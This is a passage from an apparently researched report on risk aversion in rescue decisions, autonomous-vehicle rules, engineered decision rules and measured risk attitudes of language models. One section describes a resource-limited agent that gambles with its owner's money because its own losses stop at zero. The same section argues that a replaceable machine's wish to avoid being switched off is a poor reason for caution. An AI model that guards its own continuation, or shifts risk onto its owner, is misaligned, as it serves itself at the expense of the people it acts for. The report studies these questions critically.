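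If a risk-averse person is resolute and plans over her whole life, she will treat nearly all small risks as a risk-neutral person would. She can avoid this by planning over shorter periods or by not binding herself to her plans. But then her choices depend on how she happens to group them, and *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* objects that her risk function no longer describes a stable disposition. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that arguments of this kind are not grounds for rejecting theories that permit risk aversion.

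The argument works best when the stakes are small. A choice between one life and three is likely to be among the largest a coordinator ever makes, and her everyday choices will do little to average out its risk. Zhao therefore offers a second version, in which the series contains everyone's decisions. Disease-control agencies around the world make hundreds of choices between a safe response and a riskier one that saves more people on average, and he thinks each agency should choose as it would want all of them to choose.

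This makes the number of choices any one person faces less important. Suppose 99 coordinators are each gambling on a separate rescue, and a hundredth coordinator cares about the total number of people saved by all of them. With r(p) = p², her gamble would add 1.46 to the value of the total and the safe rescue would add only 1, so she should gamble even if she never makes another decision.

But if the other 99 all choose Accident 1, her gamble is the only uncertain part of the total, and it is worth 0.75 again. Each coordinator then has a reason to play safe as long as the others do, although they would all prefer that everyone gambled. An official who settles all hundred cases can choose to gamble in every one. A large number of choices therefore gives the official control over the rest of the series, which the separate coordinators lack.

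### Copies that fail together

Everything so far depends on the gambles being independent. Zhao points out that if a single coin toss settles a hundred repetitions of a bet, nobody who refused the bet once has any reason to accept the series. The rescue centre would then be choosing between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of saving 300 and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A coordinator with r(p) = p² gives the gamble a score of 75, so she chooses the certain 100, as she did in the single case.

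Partial dependence matters too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause, such as a fault in the software that all the centres run, makes all hundred rescues succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance that the risky policy does worse rises from 0.04% to about 5%, and adding more rescues cannot bring it below 5%. The official may still reasonably gamble, since with r(p) = p² the policy is worth about 129 lives against 100, but she can no longer say that it is virtually certain to turn out better.

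A shared mistake in the probabilities is worse, because the repetition that protects the official from bad luck makes the harm from a wrong estimate more certain. Suppose every centre uses a program that puts the chance of success at 50% when it is really 30%. Over a hundred rescues, the risky policy then saves 90 people on average instead of 150, and has about a 78% chance of doing worse than the safe policy. Over a thousand rescues, that chance rises to about 99%.

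Human coordinators who trained from the same manual also share some errors, but a hundred people who judge each accident for themselves are less likely to err in the same direction than a hundred copies of one program. The long-run argument seems especially suited to machines because one design decides every case, but that is also the feature most likely to undermine it. An official who wants to rely on the argument needs evidence about how failures cluster, as well as a large number of cases.

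Samuelson also points out that a company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose. The owners reduce their risk by bringing in more owners, so that each has a smaller share. Similarly, his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets that each risked $1 to win $2. A rescue coordinator can't divide her risk this way, because she can't send a hundredth of a team to save a hundredth of a person. The more cases she takes on, the more people could die if they all went wrong.

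### When a loss ends the game

A chooser can make up for a bad start in a long series of choices only if it is still there to continue. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an artificial agent that has to stop when its resources run out. The paper builds on a model called the survival bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino. The agent chooses among several gambles in each round and adds the payoff to its budget. The game ends after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the budget reaches zero.

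The agent maximises its expected total payoff, so it has no curved utility function and no risk function. But the threat of ruin changes the total in two ways. With a budget of b, the value of an option is:

Value = expected value of the larger of the payoff and −b + expected value of continuing, if any budget is left

The first part favours boldness because the agent can't lose more than it has, while the second favours caution because a loss that ends the game also prevents the agent from earning anything later.

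In one example, the agent is an AI assistant, and its budget is the satisfaction that a user has built up during a conversation. The user leaves if this falls to zero. The assistant can choose among three replies:

| Reply | Possible payoffs | Average | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
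| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last round, the assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, because a disastrous reply can lose it only the 10 it has left. With many rounds to go and a low budget, it asks for more detail, since it has a lot to lose if the user leaves. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average payoff. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results, under certain conditions on the payoffs. They call the three patterns risk-seeking, survival-driven and risk-neutral, and acknowledge that these labels don't match the usual definitions. By those definitions, the assistant is risk-neutral about its total payoff throughout.

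The agent's owner may have different interests. In another of their examples, the agent starts with $1 and plays three rounds. In each round it can take $1 for certain or toss a coin to win or lose $10. Its best plan is to toss the coin in the first round and, if it wins, again in the second. In the third, it takes the certain dollar if it won both tosses and tosses again if it is back to $1. Counting any debt as zero, the agent finishes with $6.88 on average. But an owner who has to pay the agent's debts finishes with an average of only $1.25, and would have had $4 if the agent had taken the certain dollar every round.

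Punishing bad results more heavily doesn't solve this problem. An agent with $1 will make the same choice whether a loss would be $10 or $10,000, because it stops at zero either way. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the owner can instead raise the reward for results that only the safer options can produce. Making the agent plan further ahead can also help. In a ten-round game, it takes the certain dollar first. The researchers tried the game on five language models, without claiming statistical significance. All five took the certain dollar first when the game had ten rounds. When it had only three rounds, the three reasoning models tossed the coin if told to compute for as long as they needed, but took the dollar if told to think briefly.

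A risk-neutral rescue centre can look cautious when a failure could close it. Suppose the authorities will close the centre after the first rescue that saves nobody. With several rescues still to come, choosing Accident 2 saves half a life more on average now but risks all the later rescues, so the centre does best to choose Accident 1 every time except the last. The risk of closure is a good reason for caution if nobody would replace the centre, because the caution then protects future victims. If an equally good centre would take over the next day, the caution protects only the centre, since future victims would lose nothing from the closure.

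The same test applies to people. A farmer close to starvation has a strong reason to avoid a gamble that a rich neighbour should accept, and the only doctor for miles may have one too. A coordinator who avoids risk to keep her job, when a competent successor is waiting, has a reason that doesn't help the victims. Machines are often easier to replace than people, so the prospect of a machine being switched off will seldom justify, on its own, caution on other people's behalf.

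### Wanting to make the difference oneself

A coordinator may also dislike the thought of having saved nobody herself, which is different from minding how few people survive.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, and that the desire to make it better oneself can conflict with this. They argue that if a person combines the second desire with risk aversion, her preferences violate a principle called stochastic dominance, and that a group of such people can defeat their own purpose.

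Under stochastic dominance, one should prefer an option that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit a northern or a southern village. A rescue boat in the north will save ten people if the flood comes there. If the coordinator moves it south, it will save eleven if the flood comes there. In either place, it will save nobody if the flood hits the other village. An even chance of saving eleven is better than an even chance of saving ten. But if she considers the difference she makes by moving the boat, she has an even chance of saving eleven more people or ten fewer. With r(p) = p², that difference scores −4.75, so she leaves the boat where it is.

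If each of the hundred coordinators is cautious about the number of people she saves herself, each will choose Accident 1, whatever the others do, and together they will save a hundred people. If they all gambled, they would almost certainly save more, with an average of 150. Someone who was just as cautious about the total would therefore want them all to gamble. Coordinators who cared about the total, by contrast, would change their minds and gamble if they knew that the other 99 were gambling.

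It would be harsh to call the wish to make a difference irrational. A person may want her life's work to amount to something, which helps explain why a donor might choose a charity with modest, dependable results over one with a small chance of a breakthrough. Greaves and colleagues claim only that the wish can lead benevolent people astray, not that it is strictly inconsistent with benevolence. But the wish is a poor justification to offer the people who needed rescuing, because they don't care which coordinator saves them.

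Designers can give machines the same fault without giving them any wishes. If each of a hundred rescue programs has to maximise a risk-averse score based on its own rescues, they will all choose Accident 1. The fault arises only if the score is both risk-averse and based on each program's own rescues. If each program maximised the expected number of people it saved, their scores would add up to the expected total and they would all gamble.

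### Blame and closeness to the harm

If a coordinator gambles and loses, the relatives of the person at Accident 1 may blame her, because that person would certainly have lived if she had sent the team there. If she plays safe, the three people at Accident 2 die, but nobody can be sure that the team would have reached them in time. A chooser who expects blame for identifiable losses, but little credit for good odds, will tend to play safe.

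This explains her caution better than it justifies it. If people blame only those who choose badly, she has to know which choice is right before she can tell whether she would deserve blame, so the prospect of blame can't help her work out which is right. If they blame anyone whose gamble fails, they blame her for bad luck. That may hurt her badly, and her suffering counts for something. But on average the safe choice saves half a life fewer than the gamble, and it is hard to see how sparing her an undeserved reproach could make up for that.

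Thoma observes that the owner of a self-driving car is closer to a crash than its designers are. The owner decided to use the car, may have to supervise it, may be in danger, and may have to live with the memory of what it did. She thinks it is a considerable burden to have to feel responsible for a choice one neither made nor would have made. This gives designers some reason to take account of owners' attitudes to risk. It doesn't show that those attitudes should be cautious, since an owner who is willing to take risks could be just as distressed by a cautious choice the car made.

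A driver may stay in her lane to obey a constraint against swerving towards people, rather than out of caution. Zhao sets constraints aside, including those on actively imposing a risk of harm, so his long-run argument applies to the rescue centre, but extending it to the car would require further argument.

A machine that can't be blamed may still have to be programmed to respect such constraints, because the person who decides how it behaves is a moral agent. If programming a machine to do something were always exempt from the constraints on doing it, anyone could escape a prohibition by delegating the act. This is an objection to the argument that constraints apply only to moral agents, so a car that isn't one might be free to minimise expected deaths where a human driver would not be. On that argument, the car can no more wrong a pedestrian than a falling rock can.

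The constraint may still apply differently to the person who programs the car. A driver faces a particular pedestrian and carries particular passengers, while a designer who settles 100,000 cases in advance doesn't know who will be involved and expects some people to die whichever policy she chooses. She can't claim that staying in lane merely lets things happen, since she sends the cars out. This weakens the case for staying in lane, though someone who thinks that swerving into a person's path wrongs him in a special way can say that a designer who programs cars to swerve has arranged for that wrong to happen thousands of times. The two sides disagree about what counts as harming someone, and would still disagree if both were risk-neutral.

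So blame, closeness and the wish to make a difference give the chooser no reason to weigh chances differently on the victims' behalf. They explain why human choosers are often cautious, but a machine without them lacks no reason that the victims would want it to have. The number of choices and the threat of ruin can justify a different act without changing anyone's attitude to risk. An official with r(p) = p² who adopts the risky policy for a hundred independent rescues is as cautious as before, and still values the policy at about eight lives fewer than it saves on average. A risk-neutral centre that faces closure plays safe because it has more to lose.

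## How people decide and how machines are built to decide

Each coordinator so far has followed a single formula, such as r(p) = p². Most people are less consistent, and psychologists have tried to describe how they choose. Engineers, by contrast, have to decide how a machine will choose before it makes any choices.

### How prospect theory works

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the most influential description of how people choose under risk. It does not prescribe how they should choose. Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) and estimated its parameters from choices about money.

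On this theory, a person starts from a reference point, often the way things are now, and treats each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to it. Each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Losses also matter more than gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the value of an outcome x is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

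She also replaces probabilities with decision weights. If she has a chance p of a gain and otherwise gets nothing, the weight is:

w(p) = p^0.61 ÷ [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

For losses, the exponent is 0.69 instead of 0.61. The gamble's score is the weight multiplied by the value of the gain or loss. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, a 50% chance 42%, and a 95% chance 79%. If a gamble has several possible gains, their weights depend on how the gains rank, much as in Buchak's theory, but prospect theory weights gains and losses separately.

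The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, but a 95% chance at only $78. A 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance only as bad as losing $84. So the students sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Twenty-two of the 25 showed all four tendencies. Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion, and students who were more cautious about gains tended to be bolder about losses.

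The scores here are new calculations that apply Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to Thoma's rescue case, assuming that people treat lives as they treat dollars. If the coordinator counts each life saved as a gain, Accident 1 scores 1. Saving three people has a value of 3^0.88, or 2.63, so a 50% chance of it scores 0.421 × 2.63 = 1.11, and she sends the team to Accident 2. A 34% chance scores 0.339 × 2.63 = 0.89, so she picks Accident 1. She would switch to Accident 2 when the chance reached about 42%. At 34%, her decision weight is almost the same as the probability, so her caution comes from valuing the second and third lives less than the first, not from pure risk aversion.

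Thoma expects many people to pick Accident 1 even when the gamble has a 50% chance. The 1992 medians narrowly predict the opposite, and later estimates make it too close to call. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, the results fit the shape prospect theory describes, but the value curve for gains bent more than the 1992 medians imply, with an exponent of 0.67. With these averages, the 50% gamble scores 1.03 under one common formula for the weights and 0.94 under another. The 34% gamble scores 0.80 or 0.71, so we can be more confident that people will play safe there.

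Loss aversion looks fairly robust. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 1.955 across 607 estimates, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Estimates of other parameters vary a great deal. Imai and colleagues found that the method of measurement predicted the results better than any other feature of the studies, and they could explain only about a fifth of the variation in how sensitive people are to probabilities. They also cite an experiment by Ryan Oprea in which people showed the same insensitivity in equally complicated tasks that involved no risk. If decision weights come from difficulty in processing numbers, they are partly mistakes, which a designer would reproduce by building those weights into a machine.

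The theory does not cover the lane case. Its weighting formula fits probabilities between 5% and 95%, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports how people chose when lives were at risk. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless something was done, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The safe programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and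 a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Dividing the numbers by 200 turns the programmes into a choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving three, which is almost exactly the 34% variant of the rescue. So the experiment gives some support to Thoma's intuition that people would pick Accident 1 in that variant, but only when the choice is described in terms of saving lives.

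Prospect theory attributes the reversal to a change of reference point. The same can happen to the coordinator, who has four people in danger. The table shows her scores, again calculated for this report from the 1992 medians.

| Reference point | Accident 1 | Accident 2, 50% chance | Accident 2, 34% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 1 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Everybody survives | −5.92 | −4.69 | −5.25 |
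| The person at Accident 1 survives | 0 | −0.25 | −0.63 |

In the 34% variant, a coordinator picks Accident 1 if she counts survivors and Accident 2 if she counts deaths. When the chance is 50%, she avoids the gamble only if she thinks of the person at Accident 1 as already safe. Going to Accident 2 then means risking the loss of one life to gain two, and loss aversion leads her to choose Accident 1. People who share Thoma's intuition may see the case this way, though nobody seems to have tested it.

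These choices would be hard to defend to the victims by citing the reference point, since the victims' situation is the same in every row. Buchak's theory avoids this problem because a coordinator with r(p) = p² makes the same choice whether she counts survivors or deaths.

Other questions about epidemics show how much certainty matters. Most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble would kill 80 people on average. But they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Buchak's theory can allow this pair of choices, as it allows Allais's. It can't allow the choices people made when Tversky and Kahneman split the second problem into stages. They told respondents that there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and that lives were at risk only if it did. In that case, the options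 were a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall chances were still 10% and 8%, but people chose as if the virus were already known to carry the disease.

People also tend to consider decisions one at a time. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices together, and 73% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those choices gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they won or lost. When another 86 students saw the gambles already combined, all of them chose the better one. People who don't combine two gambles presented together are unlikely to think of a rescue as one of a hundred.

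### Real money and other people's risks

Experiments on moral choice don't put real lives at stake, so it matters whether people can predict how they would act when the stakes are high. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) tested this with money. Their subjects made ten choices between a safer gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each gamble rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer gamble four times and then switches to the riskier one.

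Subjects made 5.2 safe choices on average. When the experimenters multiplied the prizes and paid them in cash, the average rose to 6.0 at 20 times the original stakes, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times, though only 19 people took part at 50 times and 18 at 90 times. When the same large prizes were hypothetical, the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3.

The economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that everyone had played for small prizes before large ones, so experience might explain the rise in safe choices. In a 2005 follow-up to *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury gave each subject only one list of choices. Multiplying real prizes by 20 still raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying imaginary prizes raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. Holt and Laury conclude that people who imagine high stakes usually underestimate how far they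 will go to avoid risk. If the same is true when lives are at stake, a coordinator making a real decision may be more cautious than her questionnaire answers suggest.

The coordinator also decides for others, and people might be more careful with someone else's life or money than with their own. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference, but wording mattered. When financial decisions were worded as gains, people were more cautious for themselves than for others, and when they were worded as losses, people took more risks for themselves. Wording therefore seems to sway people less when the money is someone else's. In medical decisions, a difference appeared only when the wording was about losses.

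Most of this research used members of the public. But in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar reports four experiments with professionals from various fields, who read scenarios set in their own kind of work. They chose for others almost exactly as they chose for themselves. So people don't seem to follow Buchak's principle of extra caution on behalf of strangers. This weakens any claim that the principle captures how most people already think about risks to others, though it doesn't refute the principle itself.

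### What a machine maximises

Designers of decision-making machines usually start with a performance measure, a score for how well things have gone. Thoma quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which says that a rational agent should select the action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge.

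Such an agent maximises its expected score, so it is risk-neutral about that score. If the measure is the number of lives saved, the rescue centre sends the team to Accident 2. This is expected utility theory on the substantive reading. In the textbook, an agent can also have its own utility function for choosing what to do, but this function is an internal copy of the performance measure.

An agent can be risk-neutral about its score without being risk-neutral about lives. If the designer scores outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved, a centre that maximises its expected score picks Accident 1. A designer can also produce caution unintentionally. If the measure is the share of missions that save at least one person, Accident 1 scores 100% and Accident 2 scores 50%, so the centre avoids the gamble.

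Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, has the same neutrality built in. The program receives a numerical reward after each step, and its return is the total of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

Return = r₁ + d·r₂ + d²·r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and d is a number between 0 and 1. In the standard method, training adjusts the program to maximize its average return. If the program tries both accidents thousands of times in simulation, with one unit of reward for each life saved, its average return will approach 1 for Accident 1 and 1.5 for Accident 2. The spread of the results has no effect on the comparison.

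A program trained this way can still behave cautiously if it has learned badly. Suppose it tries each accident twice, then always picks the one with the better average so far. There is a 25% chance that both attempts at Accident 2 fail, and then it will send every later team to Accident 1. It would look risk-averse, but the cause would be a poor estimate, which more practice could correct.

### Building caution in

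Engineers who don't want a risk-neutral machine can change what it maximises. With exponential utility, an old method in control engineering, the machine maximises the average of −e^(−aX) instead of the average return X. A larger value of a makes it more cautious. The numbers below, and those for the other methods, are new calculations based on Thoma's cases.

If X is the number of lives saved, the centre picks Accident 1 over the 50% gamble when a is above 0.48, and over the 34% gamble when a is above 0.02. If deaths are counted as negative, the car stays in its lane when a is above ln 2, about 0.69. At a = 0.6, therefore, the centre would avoid both gambles, but the car would change lanes.

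Exponential utility is convenient because people who are safe whatever happens don't affect the choice, whereas with a square-root curve 96 safe neighbours were enough to reverse it. Its drawback is that caution grows very fast with the stakes. With a = 0.1, the centre prefers a 50% chance of saving three people to saving one for certain, but it also prefers saving seven for certain to a 50% chance of saving a million. Holt and Laury found the same problem when they compared exponential utility with their subjects' choices. A parameter value that predicted five safe choices at low stakes predicted nine at 20 times the stakes, while the subjects averaged six.

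Another approach is worst-case optimisation. Its simplest form, maximin, keeps the car in its lane. More often, engineers give the machine a range of possible probabilities and have it follow Γ-maximin, which compares options by their worst expected result. If each probability might be up to twice the estimate, the worst case is 0.006 expected deaths for staying and 0.004 for changing lanes, so the car still changes lanes. It stays only if the highest plausible chance of a crash is more than half the highest plausible chance of hitting the pedestrian. The choice then depends on which danger the car's sensors measure less reliably, not on a dislike of risk.

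A machine using conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, compares actions by their average result in the worst cases. The designer chooses what fraction of cases to count. At 100% the measure is the same as expected value, and as the fraction approaches zero it approaches maximin. Suppose the fraction is 1%, and in the worst 1% of lane changes, one in ten is a crash that kills two people and the rest are harmless. The average for that 1% is 0.2 deaths.

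| Worst fraction | Average deaths if the car stays | Average deaths if it changes lanes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | Stay |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | Change lanes |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.04 | Change lanes |

The car stays in its lane if the fraction is below 0.2% and changes lanes if it is above. Fractions of a few per cent, which are common in finance, would therefore make the car change lanes, as risk neutrality would. But in the rescue case, a fraction of 5% is extremely cautious. If the chance of saving the three is 95% or lower, the worst 5% of cases are all failures, so the gamble scores 0 and the centre picks Accident 1 however likely success is within that range, as it would under maximin.

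This method is a special case of Buchak's theory. If it averages the worst fraction f of results, the risk function r(p) is 0 until p reaches 1 − f and then rises in a straight line to 1. As in her theory, the choice can depend on how many cases the machine evaluates together. With a fraction of 0.1%, a single car stays in its lane. For 100,000 independent cases evaluated together, the worst 0.1% of results average about 270 deaths if the cars change lanes and about 360 if they stay, so the same fraction favours changing. An engineer therefore needs to specify both the fraction and the number of cases to evaluate together.

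### Rules for cars

Many philosophers who have proposed rules for self-driving cars, including Geoff Keeling, assume risk neutrality, as Thoma observes. Derek Leben is an exception. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), he proposes that in an unavoidable collision the car should estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and choose the manoeuvre under which the lowest of those chances is highest. He argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

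Leben's rule is a form of maximin, but in Thoma's dual carriageway case it has the car change lanes, whereas ordinary maximin has it stay. Ordinary maximin avoids the worst possible outcome, which is the death of both passengers if the car changes lanes. Leben's rule instead maximizes the lowest chance of survival that any person faces. If the car stays, the lowest chance is the pedestrian's, at 99.7%. If it changes lanes, the lowest is 99.9%, for each of the two passengers.

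In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling objects that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst off. Suppose a car can expose either one person to a 1.1% chance of death or ten people to a 1% chance each. Leben's rule would have it expose the ten, although that means 0.1 expected deaths instead of 0.011. Rawls's argument for maximin also fits the case badly, because it assumes that nobody knows the probabilities, and Leben's car needs them to apply the rule.

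Engineers have tried to combine several of these concerns. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp describe a planner that estimates the risk each possible path poses to each road user. It calculates this risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The planner then weighs the paths by five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and don't exceed a maximum acceptable risk. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

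On Thoma's figures, changing lanes gives a lower total risk, a lower risk for the person most exposed and a more even spread. The planner could favour staying only because of responsibility or the cap, for example if it assigned the approaching car's passengers less responsibility for the danger than the pedestrian. It multiplies harm by probability, so it is neutral about each person's risk. Its ethical terms add to expected value a concern for who bears the risk, which isn't an attitude to risk.

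The public may want something else. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Björn Meder and colleagues report two studies with 1,638 participants in which a car had to either brake in its lane or swerve, and either manoeuvre might hit someone. Participants' preferences changed with the probabilities when they knew them, but many regarded staying in lane as a reasonable default, even where it did not minimise expected harm. This fits Thoma's guess about her lane case, but it doesn't show that people are averse to the worst outcome. They may object to swerving, or think a normal driver would brake in lane.

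Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied ordinary driving instead, where a car shifts small risks between road users by choosing its position on the road. In a representative survey in Germany, participants marked on an interactive picture where the car should drive. They accepted some risk to themselves, as the car's occupants, to protect other people, and did not simply try to avoid collisions. The same people might choose differently in their own cars, as Holt and Laury's subjects did when the money became real.

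### The designer's frame

A machine that maximises expected lives saved would rank the options the same way under both wordings of the disease problem. Its scores for the two accidents are 1 and 1.5 if it counts survivors, and −3 and −2.5 if it counts deaths, so Accident 2 scores half a life higher either way. Moving the zero point doesn't change the rankings under exponential utility or conditional value at risk either. But the designer's choice of measure can still influence a machine's decisions the way wording influences a person's, as with the centre scored on successful missions. The main difference is that someone else can read the measure and object to it, while a person's reference point is usually hidden even from her. A designer who builds the public's answers to dilemmas into the measure also builds in the effects of wording on those answers.

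Machines are also more consistent than people. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would have been perfect agreement. A program with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same inputs until somebody retrains it. This makes its choices easier to check in advance, but it also means that the centre with a = 0.1 will turn down the chance to save a million people just as it would any other gamble. A human coordinator would probably notice that something had gone wrong and drop the rule.

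Someone has to choose a machine's decision weights, unlike the average person's. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two arrangements for programs that act on a user's behalf. If the program is a proxy, it should copy the user's attitude to risk. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set the attitude or tightly limit it. Copying the user's attitude requires measuring it, and Imai and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the method. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

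People may ignore a 0.1% chance entirely, and they seldom add up decisions that belong together. A machine can count small chances and add up related decisions, but it ignores whatever its designers left out of the measure, such as the unfairness of always putting the same person at risk. If it uses conditional value at risk, it also ignores every improvement outside the worst fraction of outcomes. Researchers can find these omissions in the machines described here by reading the rule. A language model has no line of code that sets its attitude to risk, so researchers have to infer one from its choices, as they do with people.

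## Risk attitudes measured in language models

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of existing writing. They then train it to follow instructions, to give answers that people rate highly and, increasingly, to reason through mathematical problems. Any rule the model has for weighing chances is stored somewhere in the billions of numbers that this training adjusts.

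### From scores to choices

The last step from scores to an answer is simple. Suppose a model must answer A or B, and the scores of those two tokens are a and b. Leaving all other tokens aside:

Probability of answering A = e^(a/T) ÷ [e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)]

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If A's score is 0.5 higher, the model answers A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99% of the time at 0.1. A model that nearly always picks the safe option may therefore have only a slight leaning towards it.

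Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same formula to describe human choices. Economists have to infer the scores for people, but they can read them directly in a model whose internal workings are public. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and made them answer with a single token and no reasoning. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. They reliably rejected investments that had both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation, and they ranked the rest consistently.

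The strength of the models' preferences was less reliable. Moving an investment to another place in the menu could change its score, as could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the others. Such shifts alter the choice only when a model is close to indifferent, but that is where experimenters have to look for a certainty equivalent. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one open model to show preset degrees of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.

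### A coin toss for twenty tokens

Mikaelson and colleagues built a much wider set of tests from one kind of choice, between a certain amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. The basic task is the one described earlier, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which are points in a game, not pieces of text. Each model was offered each of the eleven certain payments 50 times. The researchers then fitted a curve to how often the model took each payment. The model's certainty equivalent is the payment at which the curve crosses 50%.

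A risk-neutral model turns down a payment of 9 tokens and accepts one of 11. At 10, the payment and the gamble are equally good. If the model takes the payment there, the curve crosses between 9 and 10 and the method gives about 9.5. If it takes the gamble, the result is about 10.5. Mikaelson and colleagues accordingly count a result of 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral. A difference of up to one token between two results may therefore show only how a model breaks a tie.

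Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's full-size models moved towards neutrality with each generation, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily but ended within half a token of neutral. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that before this shift, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, models gambled more, became less averse to losses and chose less randomly, but their estimated risk aversion did not change significantly.

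Newer models also gave steadier answers. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues reversed the order of the options, changed the answer format, and presented the eleven payments together or one at a time. They rewrote the prompt in 37 ways, including in the style of a legal contract or a drill sergeant, and tried 31 variants of an extra sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a warning that a poker group would see the answer. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. The certainty equivalent of Claude Opus 5 shifted by up to 1.46 tokens, and its answers varied more when the researchers repeated exactly the same question.

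The preprint's text calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" than the other models, apparently by mistake. The accompanying table lists deviations, and those for Opus 5 are larger, so it was the least stable of the four.

### Larger sums and other beneficiaries

A model that is risk-neutral about 20 tokens may not be risk-neutral about large sums of money. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which rose from $10 to $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues give risk aversion a negative sign in this test, but in the table a positive premium means aversion. Each figure in the table is a share of the gamble's expected value.

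| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |

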